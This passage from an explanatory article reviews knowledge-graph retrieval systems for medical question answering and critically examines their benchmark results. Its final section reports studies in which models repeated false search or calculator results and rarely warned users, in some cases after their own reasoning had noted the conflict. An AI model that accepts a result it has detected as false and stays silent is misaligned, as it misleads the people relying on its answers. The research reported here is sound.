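A program can also learn from past cases which paths tend to be useful. *Leveraging Medical Knowledge Graphs Into Large Language Models for Diagnosis Prediction* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes DR.KNOWS, a system that does this for hospital notes. Doctors' daily notes usually end with a plan that lists the patient's current diagnoses. DR.KNOWS receives earlier parts of the note and has to help a language model predict that list.

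Its graph consists of SNOMED CT concepts from the UMLS. A physician reduced the 270 types of relation to the 107 most relevant to diagnosis. The search then runs as follows:

1. A linker finds the medical concepts in the note, about 16 per note in the public dataset MIMIC-III.
2. The program collects every edge that leads from these concepts to a neighbour.
3. A neural network turns each path into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and scores the path against the note.
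4. The program keeps the best few nodes and repeats the process from there for a second hop.
5. It writes the best paths into the prompt as chains of names and arrows.

The more successful of two scoring methods starts from three vectors, one for the text of the note (*x*), one for its list of concepts (*v*) and one for the path (*p*):

α = Σ W_abc · x_a · v_b · p_c

The sum covers every combination of one number from each vector. The weights W determine how much each combination counts, and another small network turns the result into the final score. During training, the program adjusts the weights so that paths ending at a diagnosis in the doctor's plan score higher than paths ending elsewhere. The score therefore reflects which paths accompanied correct diagnoses in past notes. It doesn't measure whether the links in a path justify the diagnosis.

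Gao and colleagues first tested the search without a language model, comparing it with a baseline that lists only the medical concepts already in the note.

| Notes | Method | Recall | Precision | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | List concepts in the note | 56.9% | 13.6% | 21.1% |
| MIMIC-III | DR.KNOWS | 37.1% | 19.1% | 25.2% |
| University of Wisconsin | List concepts in the note | 90.1% | 12.4% | 20.1% |
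| University of Wisconsin | DR.KNOWS | 44.6% | 22.4% | 25.7% |

DR.KNOWS returned a more precise list, but about four in five of its concepts were wrong, and it missed more than half of the correct diagnoses. Its recall across all correct diagnoses is probably even lower, because the test counted only those within two hops of a concept in the note.

Even so, the paths helped language models somewhat. The F-score for diagnoses rose from 26.2% to 27.8% for T5, a small model trained for the task. For GPT-3.5, it rose from 21.0% to 26.0% with five worked examples in the prompt. Without examples, it rose from 16.0% to 18.2%, but the output's wording matched the doctors' own lists less closely. Two medical professionals also judged GPT-3.5's explanations for 92 notes. They found the reasoning correct in 51 cases with the paths and 46 without. They found omissions in 15 cases with the paths and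 9 without, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Some of the failures began with linking. One note recorded "no known drug allergies", but the linker picked out "drug allergy" and the search followed it to an allergy to dimetindene, an antihistamine. The path contradicted the note it was supposed to explain. The same search also found cirrhosis of the liver, a correct diagnosis, but GPT-3.5 left it out of its answer.

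### Having a model write the query

Graph databases have query languages that request exact patterns of nodes and edges. In Cypher, one of the most widely used, a request for propranolol's contraindications might look like this:

```
MATCH (d:Drug {name: "propranolol"})
      -[:CONTRAINDICATED_IN]->(x:Disease)
RETURN x.name
```

The database returns every disease that matches the query, so asthma can't be left out because of a low similarity score. The weak point is translating the question into a query. If a language model writes `TREATS` instead of `CONTRAINDICATED_IN`, the query still runs and returns hypertension. If it uses a brand name that the graph doesn't store, the query returns nothing, just as it would for a drug with no contraindications. Developers can avoid some of these errors by writing fixed query templates in advance, but the templates cover fewer kinds of question.

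In *SAGE*, Titiya, Khoja and colleagues (2026) tested a system of this kind on PrimeKG. A language model receives the question and a list of the graph's node and edge types, then writes a plan that alternates between Cypher queries and searches for nodes with a similar meaning. If the plan returns nothing, the system uses ordinary text search instead. On 98 questions written by people, the first 20 results contained on average 63.6% of the correct answers, compared with 52.7% for a text search that combined keywords and meaning. Adding some neighbours of the retrieved nodes raised the system's average to 66.4%, so about a third of the correct answers were still missing.

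The team sorted the failures by hand. About 31% came from a condition in the question that the query did not apply correctly, such as a number or a date. Another 22% came from choosing the wrong type of node or edge, which never happened on the shopping and academic graphs in the same study, where there are fewer types to confuse than in PrimeKG. In a further 22% of failures, the query was too loose and returned too many results, and in 12%, the question and the graph used different terms, abbreviations or units.

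### Searching summaries: MedGraphRAG

Some questions are too broad for a search that starts from individual nodes. For these, Microsoft's GraphRAG system divides a graph into groups of related entities, has a language model summarise each group in advance, and searches the summaries when a user asks a question. This works better for giving an overview of a large collection than for finding an exception. A summary of the facts about beta-blockers might mention high blood pressure, heart failure and "caution in lung disease" but omit the advice on asthma.

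MedGraphRAG tries to keep the overview without losing the detail. It first appeared in August 2024 as the preprint *Medical Graph RAG* (2024), and Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Graph RAG*, published the final version at ACL, a major conference on language processing. Its graph has three layers:

- **User documents.** In the tests these were hospital records from MIMIC-IV.
- **Medical literature.** This layer draws on 4.8 million papers and 30,000 textbooks.
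- **Definitions.** The bottom layer is the UMLS.

A language model extracts entities from the documents and writes a short description of each one. The program converts the descriptions into vectors and compares them by cosine similarity:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If an entity in a patient's record and an entity in a paper score at least 0.5, the program links them and labels the paper's entity as a reference. It links the literature to UMLS definitions in the same way. Such a link means that two descriptions are about similar things, but it does not establish that the paper supports the statement in the record, since a description of propranolol as safe in asthma would be very similar to one that calls it dangerous.

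The language model then names the relations between entities in each passage, which produces many small graphs. It labels each graph with tags under headings such as symptoms, patient history and medication. The program repeatedly merges the most similar sets of tags into broader summaries, building a hierarchy of up to 12 levels.

To answer a question, the system first searches from the top down. It tags the question, picks the closest summary at the top level, then the closest one beneath it, and continues until it reaches one small graph. From that graph it takes the 60 entities most similar to the question, along with their neighbours. This is fast because the system ignores most of the graph, but it cannot recover from a wrong choice. If each choice were right 95% of the time, independently of the others, five choices would all be right only 77% of the time.

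The model drafts an answer from the retrieved entities and relations, then goes back up the hierarchy and revises the draft at each level using that level's summary. Wu, Zhu and colleagues found that four levels worked best for GPT-4 and five for the other models. With more levels, the summaries became less relevant and accuracy fell. Each question takes around 70 seconds.

One of the paper's examples concerns a patient with heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. Microsoft's GraphRAG recommended general lung treatments and did not account for the fact that some of them can worsen heart failure. MedGraphRAG suggested cardioselective beta-blockers. The GraphRAG graph also contained these drugs, but the search never returned them because more general neighbours filled the available places. The same failure appeared in the propranolol calculation,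 but this example shows it in a real system.

### What MedGraphRAG's results support

Wu, Zhu and colleagues tested six language models with the same documents and four retrieval set-ups. The accuracy on MedQA was as follows:

| Model | No retrieval | Text retrieval | GraphRAG | MedGraphRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 42.7% | 48.1% | 52.3% | 65.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 43.7% | 56.2% | 55.1% | 69.2% |
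| Llama 3 8B | 59.8% | 64.3% | 64.8% | 74.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 72.1% | 82.3% | 84.1% | 88.4% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 59.0% | 64.5% | 65.1% | 71.8% |
| GPT-4 | 78.2% | 88.1% | 88.9% | 91.3% |

MedGraphRAG scored highest with every model, but its lead over text retrieval was 17.4 points with Llama 2 13B and only 3.2 with GPT-4. Text retrieval alone accounted for 9.9 of the 13.1 points that GPT-4 gained over answering without documents. The models tested date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones are much stronger. Because the strongest model tested gained least from the graph, these results give little reason to expect a large gain on the same exam today.

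An ablation, a test that adds or removes one component at a time, suggests that the three-layer graph improved accuracy more than the new search method did. With GPT-4, replacing GraphRAG's graph with the three-layer graph raised MedQA accuracy from 88.9% to 91.1%, and adding the new search method raised it to 91.3%. On two other benchmarks, the graph also added more than the search: 3.9 points versus 1.5 on PubMedQA, and 3.7 versus 0.6 on MedMCQA.

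The team also used two fact-checking datasets to test whether the system bases its answers on evidence. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 70.9% to 83.4% on PubHealth and from 71.4% to 86.5% on FakeHealth. However, the literature layer included the evidence publications from both datasets. This is a serious problem for PubHealth, because the system can look up the verdict on a claim. Kotonya and Toni (2020), in *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking for Public Health Claims*, built that dataset by pairing each claim with the full text of a fact-check or news article that discusses whether it is true. One claim is that watching *Peppa Pig* raises a child's risk of autism, and the accompanying explanation is that the supposed Harvard study does not exist.

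The rise from 70.9% to 83.4% therefore shows that MedGraphRAG can find and use an article about a claim, but not that it can check a new claim against the medical literature. Comparing it with other retrieval methods is fairer because they had the same articles, and MedGraphRAG scored 6.1 points above text retrieval.

FakeHealth, a less clear-cut case, contains health news stories and separate expert reviews that rate them (Dai, Sun and Wang, 2020, *Ginger Cannot Cure Cancer*). The implementation notes for MedGraphRAG mention adding only the stories, which would not reveal the ratings. But the model has to judge those same stories, so a version with retrieval has an obvious advantage over one without it.

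Finally, seven clinicians and five laypeople rated longer answers to 170 questions. On the 120 questions drawn from standard medical benchmarks, MedGraphRAG scored 94 for correctness, against 88 to 91 for three other systems that cite sources. It scored 92 for citation precision, against 80 to 86, and 86 for citation recall, against 74 to 77. However, the published scores combine the clinicians' ratings with the laypeople's. The comparison also left out text retrieval and GraphRAG, which were in the main experiment, so the ratings cannot separate the effect of the graph from that of the rest of the system.

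## Reasoning across several linked facts

Ordinary text search can usually find a passage that states a single fact, because the passage tends to share words with the question. Questions that need several linked facts are harder, and they are the strongest reason to use a graph. The risk is that a chain of true facts can look like an argument even when the facts don't support the conclusion.

### Facts that don't resemble the question

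Suppose a patient on propranolol is about to start the antidepressant fluoxetine and asks whether the two drugs affect each other. One document states that fluoxetine inhibits CYP2D6, a liver enzyme. Another states that CYP2D6 helps break down propranolol. Together they suggest that fluoxetine could raise the level of propranolol in the blood. Each document may mention only one of the drugs, and the patient has probably never heard of the enzyme. A search that ranks passages by similarity to the question may therefore place pages about depression in heart patients, or beta-blockers for anxiety, above these two documents.

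In a graph, the two facts share a node:

(fluoxetine, inhibits, CYP2D6)

(CYP2D6, breaks down, propranolol)

A program that searches the graph from both drugs will reach the enzyme that links them, however the original documents were worded. This advantage should grow with the length of the chain. In a two-edge chain, each fact includes one of the drugs in the question, but a third edge adds a middle fact that includes neither.

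Text retrieval can partly address this problem. A developer can let the system search again using terms from its first results, so that a passage about fluoxetine prompts a search for CYP2D6. If a drug label states the interaction in one sentence, a single passage is enough. The number of hops a question needs therefore depends on both the medical facts and how the sources record them.

### A path is not a proof

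Now take a path that leads nowhere:

(propranolol, treats, hypertension)

(hypertension, often accompanies, asthma)

The path from propranolol through hypertension to asthma supports no conclusion about using propranolol in asthma, because the same pattern of relations fits both drugs that are dangerous in asthma and drugs that aren't. Propranolol is dangerous in asthma. Amlodipine also treats hypertension and so has the same path to asthma, but asthma is not a reason to avoid it.

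Some relations compose, meaning that two edges in a row justify a third. The clearest example is "is a kind of". Propranolol is a kind of non-selective beta-blocker, which is a kind of beta-blocker, so propranolol is a kind of beta-blocker. "Is part of" usually works the same way in anatomy. Most clinical relations compose only under extra conditions, and some never do.

| Chain | Possible conclusion | Does it follow? |
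|---|---|---|
| A is a kind of B; B is a kind of C | A is a kind of C | Yes |
| A drug is a kind of B; B is contraindicated in a disease | The drug is contraindicated in the disease | Only if the warning covers every drug in B |
| A drug treats a disease; S is a kind of that disease | The drug treats S | No |
| Drug A inhibits an enzyme; the enzyme breaks down drug B | A raises the level of B | Only if the dose of A is high enough and B depends heavily on that enzyme |
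| A is associated with B; B is associated with C | A is associated with C | No |

The second row has the same problem as the Glasgow formulary, since its warning about beta-blockers has an exception for cardioselective ones. The third row fails because "treats" rarely means "treats every form of". A hypertensive emergency is a kind of hypertension, but propranolol's label excludes it.

The last row may be the most surprising, and the mathematics is short. Correlation measures association on a scale from −1 to 1. If A and B have correlation *r* and B and C have correlation *s*, the correlation between A and C can lie anywhere in this range:

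*rs* ± √((1 − *r*²)(1 − *s*²))

When *r* and *s* are both 0.5, the correlation between the ends of the chain can be anywhere from −0.5 to 1, so it can be negative even though both links are clearly positive.

A safe system would therefore need explicit rules. For the enzyme example, a pharmacologist might write a rule that warns that the level of drug B may rise if drug A strongly inhibits an enzyme at the patient's dose and that enzyme clears most of drug B. This rule needs extra fields for the strength of inhibition, the dose and the share of drug B that the enzyme clears. The retrieval systems in the previous section find paths without applying such rules, and leave the language model to infer what follows from them. A program that checks a claim by looking for a path between the entities in it has the same weakness.

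### How errors multiply

Even a valid rule gives an unreliable conclusion if the edges are wrong. If each edge is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, a chain of *n* edges is wholly right with probability *p*ⁿ:

| Accuracy of each edge | Three edges | Four edges | Five edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.970 | 0.961 | 0.951 |
| 0.95 | 0.857 | 0.815 | 0.774 |
| 0.90 | 0.729 | 0.656 | 0.590 |
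| 0.882 | 0.686 | 0.605 | 0.534 |

The last row uses the precision that Kang and colleagues measured for triples from lifestyle research. At that precision, a chain of five triples would be entirely correct only about half the time. For 95% confidence in a chain of four, each triple would need to be 98.7% accurate.

These figures assume that errors in different edges are independent, which is often false in a graph extracted from text. Suppose a program gets every edge wrong in one document out of twenty and every edge right in the rest. Each edge is right 95% of the time, but three edges from the same document are all right or all wrong together, so the chain is right 95% of the time instead of 85.7%. A faulty node has a similar effect. If a linker confuses the common cold with chronic obstructive lung disease, every edge it attaches to that node is suspect.

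Without any assumption about independence, the probability that the whole chain is right still has limits:

1 − *n*(1 − *p*) ≤ P(all right) ≤ *p*

This gives a range of 0.85 to 0.95 for three edges at 0.95, and 0.60 to 0.90 for four edges at 0.90. The lower limit is slightly below the product, so multiplying is a reasonable precaution when nobody knows how the errors are related.

Shared errors do more damage when a system treats a second path as confirmation. If two independent three-edge paths support the same conclusion and each is right with probability 0.857, the probability that at least one is right is 0.98. But if both paths rest on the same misread document, the second adds no real support.

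The value of *p* may also be too high for the edges on retrieved paths. Builders usually measure accuracy on a random sample of edges, but a path search doesn't choose edges at random. A false edge can create a shortcut between two distant parts of the graph, and a search limited to two hops may return that shortcut while missing a true path of four hops. *p*ⁿ is also only the probability that the facts in the chain are true. The conclusion may still be false when every edge is right, or it may be true for some other reason when an edge is wrong.

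### Graph and text retrieval on cancer guidelines

If graphs help most when a question requires linking facts, their advantage over text retrieval should grow with the number of facts to be linked. *When to Use Graphs in RAG* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a benchmark called GraphRAG-Bench. Half of the benchmark uses medical guidelines from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, a US alliance of cancer centres, and the other half uses old novels. The team used GPT-4.1 to turn the texts into a network of concepts, then generated questions from it at four levels.

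At Level 1, the system must give a single fact. At Level 2, it must combine linked facts, 3.45 triples on average in the medical set. At Level 3, it must summarize information, such as all the treatments available at one stage of a cancer. At Level 4, it must write a document such as a referral letter or discharge summary, which requires about ten triples.

The table compares text retrieval with four of the eleven graph set-ups on the medical questions. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the answers. Faithfulness, measured only at level 4, is the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved material supports.

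| System | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Faithfulness | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text retrieval | 64.7% | 58.6% | 65.8% | 60.6% | 36.7% | 954 |
| HippoRAG2 | 66.3% | 62.0% | 63.1% | 68.1% | 58.8% | 1,020 |
| LightRAG | 63.3% | 61.3% | 63.1% | 67.9% | 78.8% | 100,310 |
| Fast-GraphRAG | 60.9% | 61.7% | 67.9% | 65.9% | 56.1% | 4,298 |
| Microsoft GraphRAG (local search) | 38.6% | 47.0% | 41.9% | 53.1% | 32.7% | 39,821 |

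Accuracy in the columns for the four levels is a weighted score, not the share of answers that were right. Three-quarters of the score comes from comparing the statements in the answer with those in a reference answer, and one-quarter from overall similarity in meaning. Tokens are the word fragments that a model processes, and developers usually pay by the token. The token count for LightRAG is uncertain because the paper's text gives a different figure for its prompts, about 10,000 tokens.

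The best graph system beat text retrieval by 1.6 points at level 1, 3.3 at level 2, 2.1 at level 3 and 7.4 at level 4. This broadly fits the theory, but the choice of graph system mattered far more than the choice between graph and text. Only three of the eleven graph set-ups beat text retrieval at level 2, and only one did at level 3. Small leads also call for caution, because HippoRAG2 with the model Qwen2.5-14B scored 64.1% at level 2 in one of the team's experiments and 62.6% in another.

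The retrieval scores only partly support the usual explanation for the graph's advantage. At level 2, text retrieval found 86.5% of the evidence the questions needed, more than HippoRAG2 (77.0%) or LightRAG (82.9%). Guidelines tend to keep related facts close together, so a few passages can contain a whole chain. The expected gap appeared only at level 4, where text retrieval found 45.2% of the evidence, HippoRAG2 61.1% and LightRAG 81.3%. Part of that gap may exist because text retrieval could return only five passages of 256 tokens each. HippoRAG2's result is more persuasive than LightRAG's because its prompts were almost as short as those for text retrieval.

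HippoRAG2 also shows that a graph can help without supplying the evidence. It uses its graph to choose passages, then gives the model those passages as ordinary text. A reader would check the answer against the passages, as with any text retrieval system.

The more accurate answers were less complete. At level 3, answers from text retrieval covered 78.5% of the required evidence, compared with 46.1% for HippoRAG2 and 52.1% for Fast-GraphRAG. A summary of cancer treatments that omits half of what it should contain could be a serious problem, even if everything in it is correct.

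The gain in faithfulness depended on which model wrote the answers. With Qwen2.5-14B, LightRAG still scored higher than text retrieval (70.8% against 53.8%), but HippoRAG2 fell to 39.3%. The graph systems' accuracy lead at level 2, however, grew to as much as 8.7 points with Qwen. These results do not support a general claim that graph retrieval makes answers more faithful.

Xiang and colleagues built the questions from linked triples, which could favour systems that search links. But they then had GPT-4.1 add background to each question from the passage that contained its evidence, which probably made that passage easier for a text search to find.

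Graphs also take more processing to build. For one novel of about 56,000 tokens, HippoRAG2 used about 330,000 tokens to construct its graph and Microsoft's system used about 655,000. The team argues that graph retrieval becomes more worthwhile as a collection grows, because text retrieval's level 2 accuracy on the novels fell from 58.6% with a small collection to 43.2% with a large one. However, the small-collection figures for text retrieval are identical to those for the medical set at all four levels, apparently because of a copying error. If the correct figure is the 42.9% reported in the main results for the novels, accuracy barely changed.

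### Limiting the search to a small region: ReGraM

One way to keep a chain from wandering is to restrict the facts it can use. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ReGraM*, describe a system that selects a small region of PrimeKG before it starts to reason. It works as follows:

1. A language model assigns the question to one of five domains, such as drugs or diseases, and splits it into up to three sub-questions.
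2. For each sub-question, the program links the medical terms to nodes and collects the edges around them.
3. It ranks these edges and keeps the best 15.
4. The model answers each sub-question, then combines the results into a final answer.

The ranking rewards edges that resemble the sub-question and penalises those that repeat an edge already chosen:

Score(t) = 0.7 · Sim(q, t) · w − 0.3 · (highest similarity between t and any chosen edge)

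Here *q* is the sub-question, *t* is the triple and *w* is a weight between 0.5 and 1.5 that depends on the domain and the relation. For drug questions, "treats" has a weight of 1.5. The published table of weights has no entry for contraindications. If the program gave them a neutral weight of 1.0, (propranolol, treats, hypertension) with a similarity of 0.6 would start with 0.63 points, and (propranolol, contraindicated in, asthma) with a similarity of 0.7 would start with 0.49. The "treats" triple would outrank the contraindication even though the contraindication was more similar to the question.

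The next step depends on how many triples the program found. With ten or more, the model is instructed to answer only from them. With one to nine, it may propose further triples using entities from the region, and a second model trained as a reviewer accepts them, rejects them or sends them back for revision. With none, the model answers from parametric knowledge and must begin its answer with "Based on general knowledge".

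That fallback limits what the region can guarantee. Lee and colleagues describe the region as a hard boundary on reasoning, but the boundary disappears when the graph provides no relevant facts. The label is a sensible warning, but it applies to the answer to a sub-question, and the prompt for the final answer calls for a conclusive response without any instruction to keep the label. The thresholds also depend on the number of triples rather than their usefulness, so ten facts about where the body makes a protein would trigger the strictest mode for a question about side effects.

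The team compared ReGraM with KGARevion, an earlier system that has a model generate triples and then checks them against the graph. Both systems used PrimeKG and a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B.

| Measure | KGARevion | ReGraM |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, average of seven benchmarks | 46.2% | 54.2% |
| Short answers, average of seven benchmarks | 31.5% | 36.0% |
| MedQA, multiple choice | 51.7% | 54.4% |
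| MedQA, short answers | 36.5% | 51.0% |
| PubMedQA, short answers | 53.5% | 44.7% |
| Inconsistency with the reference answer (lower is better) | 46.2 | 26.4 |
| MedHallu, answers with a hallucination | 90% | 89% |

The 42.9% reduction in hallucination that Lee and colleagues report is a drop in an inconsistency score. A language model assigns this score by comparing each answer with the correct one, so it measures correctness, not whether the graph supports the answer. Scores on MedHallu, a benchmark designed to detect hallucinations, barely changed. The comparison also did not include Llama with text retrieval or without any retrieval, so it shows that ReGraM used PrimeKG better than KGARevion did, not that either system needed the graph.

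The ablations give mixed support for reasoning in steps. On multiple-choice questions, answering without splitting the question raised accuracy on three of the four benchmarks tested, including MedQA, where it rose from 54.4% to 55.4%. Removing the domain weights had a similar effect. But both features helped on MedDDx-Expert, a set of difficult diagnosis questions, where accuracy fell from 45.9% to 41.4% without splitting and to 39.3% without the weights.

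The effects were larger for short answers. MedQA accuracy fell from 51.0% to 19.8% without splitting and to 2.9% without the domain weights, but was 12.2% without either. It is odd that removing both components did less harm than removing the weights alone, and 2.9% looks more like a malfunction than a fair measure of what the weights contribute. Short-answer accuracy on MedDDx-Expert rose from 14.8% with one step to 20.8% with three, but allowing more steps brought little benefit. Accuracy stayed near 21% up to seven steps and fell to 18.0% with ten.

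Good evidence and intermediate steps do not guarantee a correct final answer. In one failure, the question described long-term bladder symptoms with frequent urination and reduced bladder capacity. ReGraM retrieved facts that pointed to interstitial cystitis, and its last sub-answer correctly named that condition as the best match, but it then chose "chronic cystitis" from the list of options.

### Training on short chains and testing on long ones

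A graph can also teach a model to combine facts before anyone asks it a question. Fonseka and Jha (2026), in *Repair Before Reinforce*, trained Qwen3-14B on questions generated from two graphs, one about diabetes and one about gastroparesis, a condition in which the stomach empties too slowly. Each graph has about 6,000 triples. The training had three stages:

1. **Single facts.** The model learned from one multiple-choice question per triple, written as a short patient case with a worked explanation.
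2. **Repair.** A second set of questions on the same triples revealed which facts the model still got wrong. Another model discarded false triples and replaced faulty questions, and the team trained the model again on the remaining failures.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model practised on about 5,500 questions with one or two hops and received a numerical reward for each answer.

The team then tested it on questions with three, four and five hops, 8,000 at each length. They also compared training questions that used only the target triple with ones that added related triples from the same text as context.

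These were the results for gastroparesis, on test questions written with context:

| Version | Three hops | Four hops | Five hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 90.0% | 87.0% | 83.5% |
| Single facts, no context | 93.6% | 90.3% | 86.2% |
| Single facts with context | 96.6% | 93.7% | 90.2% |
| With context, then reinforcement | 96.8% | 93.9% | 90.6% |
| With context, then repair | 96.8% | 93.8% | 90.6% |
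| With context, repair, then reinforcement | 98.7% | 96.2% | 93.4% |

At five hops, adding context raised the score by 4.0 points. Repair or reinforcement alone added only 0.4 points, but the two together added 3.2. The diabetes results followed the same pattern, with the full method raising the five-hop score from 81.9% before training to 94.0%. Fonseka and Jha conclude that a model needs reliable single facts before it can learn to combine them. That is plausible, but the repaired models also received more training, and none of the nine versions tested received the same amount of extra training on randomly chosen facts.

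The gains come from changing the model's parameters. The test prompt contains the patient case and four options, but no triples, so the model has no retrieved evidence to cite. This method can improve accuracy without making answers easier to check.

The reward doesn't establish that the model followed a valid chain either. A correct answer earns 0.1 points and a wrong one loses 1. A correct answer can earn up to 1.5 more if its reasoning mentions the entities on the graph path:

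coverage = (path words that appear in the reasoning) / (all words in the names of the path's entities)

The formula ignores relations, so reasoning that named propranolol, hypertension and asthma would get full coverage whether it said the drug was safe or dangerous for people with asthma.

The repair stage ended with 100% accuracy on single facts, but only after the team had removed some questions. For the gastroparesis model trained with context, they dropped 96 of the original 6,018. Of these, 47 concerned triples that a judging model had accepted as valid but that the trained model had repeatedly failed to learn. Counting those 47 as errors would lower the accuracy to 99.2%. The team also used the same questions to find failures and choose the best version after each round, so the score is weak evidence of accuracy on new questions.

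The untrained model's results offer a check on the arithmetic of compounding error. It answered 91.8% of single-fact questions correctly. If a multi-hop answer required every fact and the errors were independent, its accuracy should have fallen steeply:

| | Three hops | Four hops | Five hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted by multiplication | 77.4% | 71.0% | 65.2% |
| Predicted, with a one-in-four guess when the chain fails | 83.0% | 78.3% | 73.9% |
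| Observed | 90.0% | 87.0% | 83.5% |

Some of the difference probably comes from faulty single-fact questions, which made the starting figure too low. But the tested model may also have recognised the right answer from clues in the patient case without following each link. Fonseka and Jha told the question-writing model to avoid such shortcuts, and a second model checked that each question matched its path, but neither step shows how the tested model reached its answer. Shuffling the options usually changed accuracy by less than a point, so the model did not rely heavily on their order, but it may still have relied on clues in the case.

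The test questions also come from the same graphs as the training questions. A language model screened the test questions for medical errors, but any false triple that passed the screen would make a wrong answer count as correct. During repair, the judging model rejected (sitagliptin, cause of, fasting plasma glucose), which names a diabetes drug as a cause of the blood sugar it is meant to lower. By then, training had already used a question built from that triple.

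## How models treat the facts they are given, true or false

A false triple like the one about sitagliptin can also reach a model through its prompt. Whether it reaches the patient depends partly on how the program presents it and partly on how the model handles a supplied fact that contradicts its parametric knowledge.

### From a subgraph to lines of text

These are four common ways for a program to write the asthma warning into a prompt:

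| Form | Text in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Triple | (propranolol, contraindicated in, asthma) |
| Sentence | Propranolol is contraindicated in asthma. |
| Path | hypertension ← treats – propranolol – contraindicated in → asthma |
| Structured record | {"drug": "propranolol", "contraindicated_in": "asthma", "source": "US label, March 2024"} |

A path keeps linked facts together, and a record has room for extra fields such as the source.

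The format of the facts seems to matter less than whether the names are readable. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, compared seven formats on 125 general-knowledge questions, with six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each prompt held about 50 triples from Wikidata, a public graph. An F-score from 0 to 1 measured how well the words in each answer matched the reference answer. Five formats scored between 0.580 and 0.589. The only two that gave relations as codes, such as P166 instead of "award received", scored 0.503 and 0.495. The order of the triples made no measurable difference.

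*KG-LLM-Bench* (2025) reports a wider spread, from 0.42 for a simple structured record to 0.34 for a format full of web identifiers. Turtle, which also uses web identifiers, scored 0.35 in that benchmark but was among the best formats in Canedo's test, where the codes came with readable labels. A developer whose graph stores UMLS codes should therefore write out the names.

Turning triples into sentences makes them easy to read, but a model that writes the sentences can hide an error. *OMNIA* (2026) describes a system in which language models judge whether candidate triples are true. On one dataset, using sentences improved accuracy by over 5%. But models tended to rewrite invalid triples as plausible sentences unless the prompt told them not to. One model changed its verdict to "true" after a triple became "A member of the Theophrastaceae is a pistachio tree", although pistachios belong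 to a different plant family. A fixed template avoids this risk because it only joins the stored words.

### What "answer only from these facts" does

ReGraM's strict mode restricts the model to a list of triples headed "Verified Facts", and the heading is the same whether the triples are right or wrong.

Telling models to use only the facts they are given strongly affects their scores. When Canedo supplied no facts, the models scored 0.299 if the prompt let them answer from memory, but 0.035 if it told them to use "only the provided facts". With facts from an unrelated question, they scored 0.005 under the strict instruction, mostly because they declined to answer, and 0.231 under a looser prompt that let them combine the facts with their own knowledge. Nearly all of the 0.231 came from questions they could already answer without a graph.

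Still, a model may not follow the instruction. The strict prompt also told models to quote the triples they had used, and about 15% of the quoted triples did not match any in the prompt. Some of these mismatches may be scoring errors, since Canedo found and corrected one that affected a single format. Even a matching quotation doesn't show that the answer came from the triple, because the model could have recalled the answer first and then found a triple to fit it.

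Irrelevant facts did little harm as long as the necessary ones were present. Canedo kept the necessary facts and replaced the rest, about half of each prompt, with triples from another question. The score changed by only 0.003, though the share of quoted triples that matched the prompt fell from 91.4% to 88.8%. Canedo's result is more reassuring than *MemGraphRAG*'s finding that irrelevant material made medical answers worse, but the extra triples were about unrelated topics, and facts about a similar drug or disease would be easier to confuse with the right ones.

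The instruction to use only the supplied facts can also distort measurements of what a graph contributes. Canedo first compared models that had a graph and this instruction with models that had neither, and concluded that graph facts harmed answers to questions with three or four hops. He retracted this after giving both groups the same instruction. But the second comparison makes any graph look valuable, because a model restricted to supplied facts can hardly answer anything when it receives none. Canedo could not establish how the instruction affects answers when the facts are correct, since the result changed sign with the method of reading the answers.

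### When the evidence and the model's memory disagree

Suppose the graph contains the false triple (propranolol, recommended in, asthma). The model might follow the triple and recommend the drug, ignore it and warn the patient based on what it learned in training, or report that the triple conflicts with the answer it would otherwise give. Only the third response gives the reader a reason to check the graph.

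Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025), in *HealthContradict*, measured the first two outcomes with 81 yes-or-no health questions, such as whether coffee helps with weight loss. They paired each question with web documents that gave opposite answers, which made 920 cases. The models answered with no document, one document or both. These are the shares of correct answers:

| Model | No document | Correct one | Wrong one | Both, correct first | Both, wrong first |
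|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 97.5% | 64.5% | 94.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 80.2% | 95.5% | 42.3% | 83.3% | 78.8% |
| Meditron3-8B (medical) | 82.4% | 91.1% | 60.8% | 79.6% | 79.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.9% | 70.0% | 37.8% | 59.6% | 54.4% |

The right answer was "no" in 73.5% of cases, so the scores without documents are less impressive than they look. The changes between columns are more informative. A wrong document lowered GPT-4.1 mini's score by 38 points, and a correct one raised it by 15.

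Models also stuck to wrong answers. When Meditron3-8B was wrong without a document, it stayed wrong 38.3% of the time after receiving the correct one. When it was right without a document, a wrong one changed its answer to a wrong answer 31.9% of the time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reliance on memory was the more likely failure. But the model started out wrong in only 17.6% of cases, so it kept a wrong answer despite the correct document in about 7% of all cases, whereas the wrong document turned a right answer into a wrong one in roughly a quarter. Memory can still override the supplied text in other settings. *Task Matters* (2025) found that models did worse on tasks that required them to contradict their parametric knowledge.

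Zhang and colleagues allowed only "yes" or "no" answers, so models could not report a conflict. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) let 14 models answer freely, gave them a web search tool, and altered the search results to include a plausible wrong answer. The models repeated the wrong answer 68.0% of the time, and 56.4% of the time on questions they could answer correctly without searching. Some of the wrong answers had once been true, such as Olaf Scholz being Germany's chancellor, and so resemble stale triples in a graph. The models accepted answers unrelated to the question only 12.6% of the time.

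Across the search test and a similar one with a calculator program, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated a false result included a warning, and one model wrote most of those warnings. Models sometimes gave no warning even when they had detected the problem. When two versions of the model Qwen3 accepted a false calculation, their written reasoning noted a conflict in at least 88% of cases and contained the correct value in at least 64%. In a smaller search test, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each repeated the plausible wrong answer about half the time.

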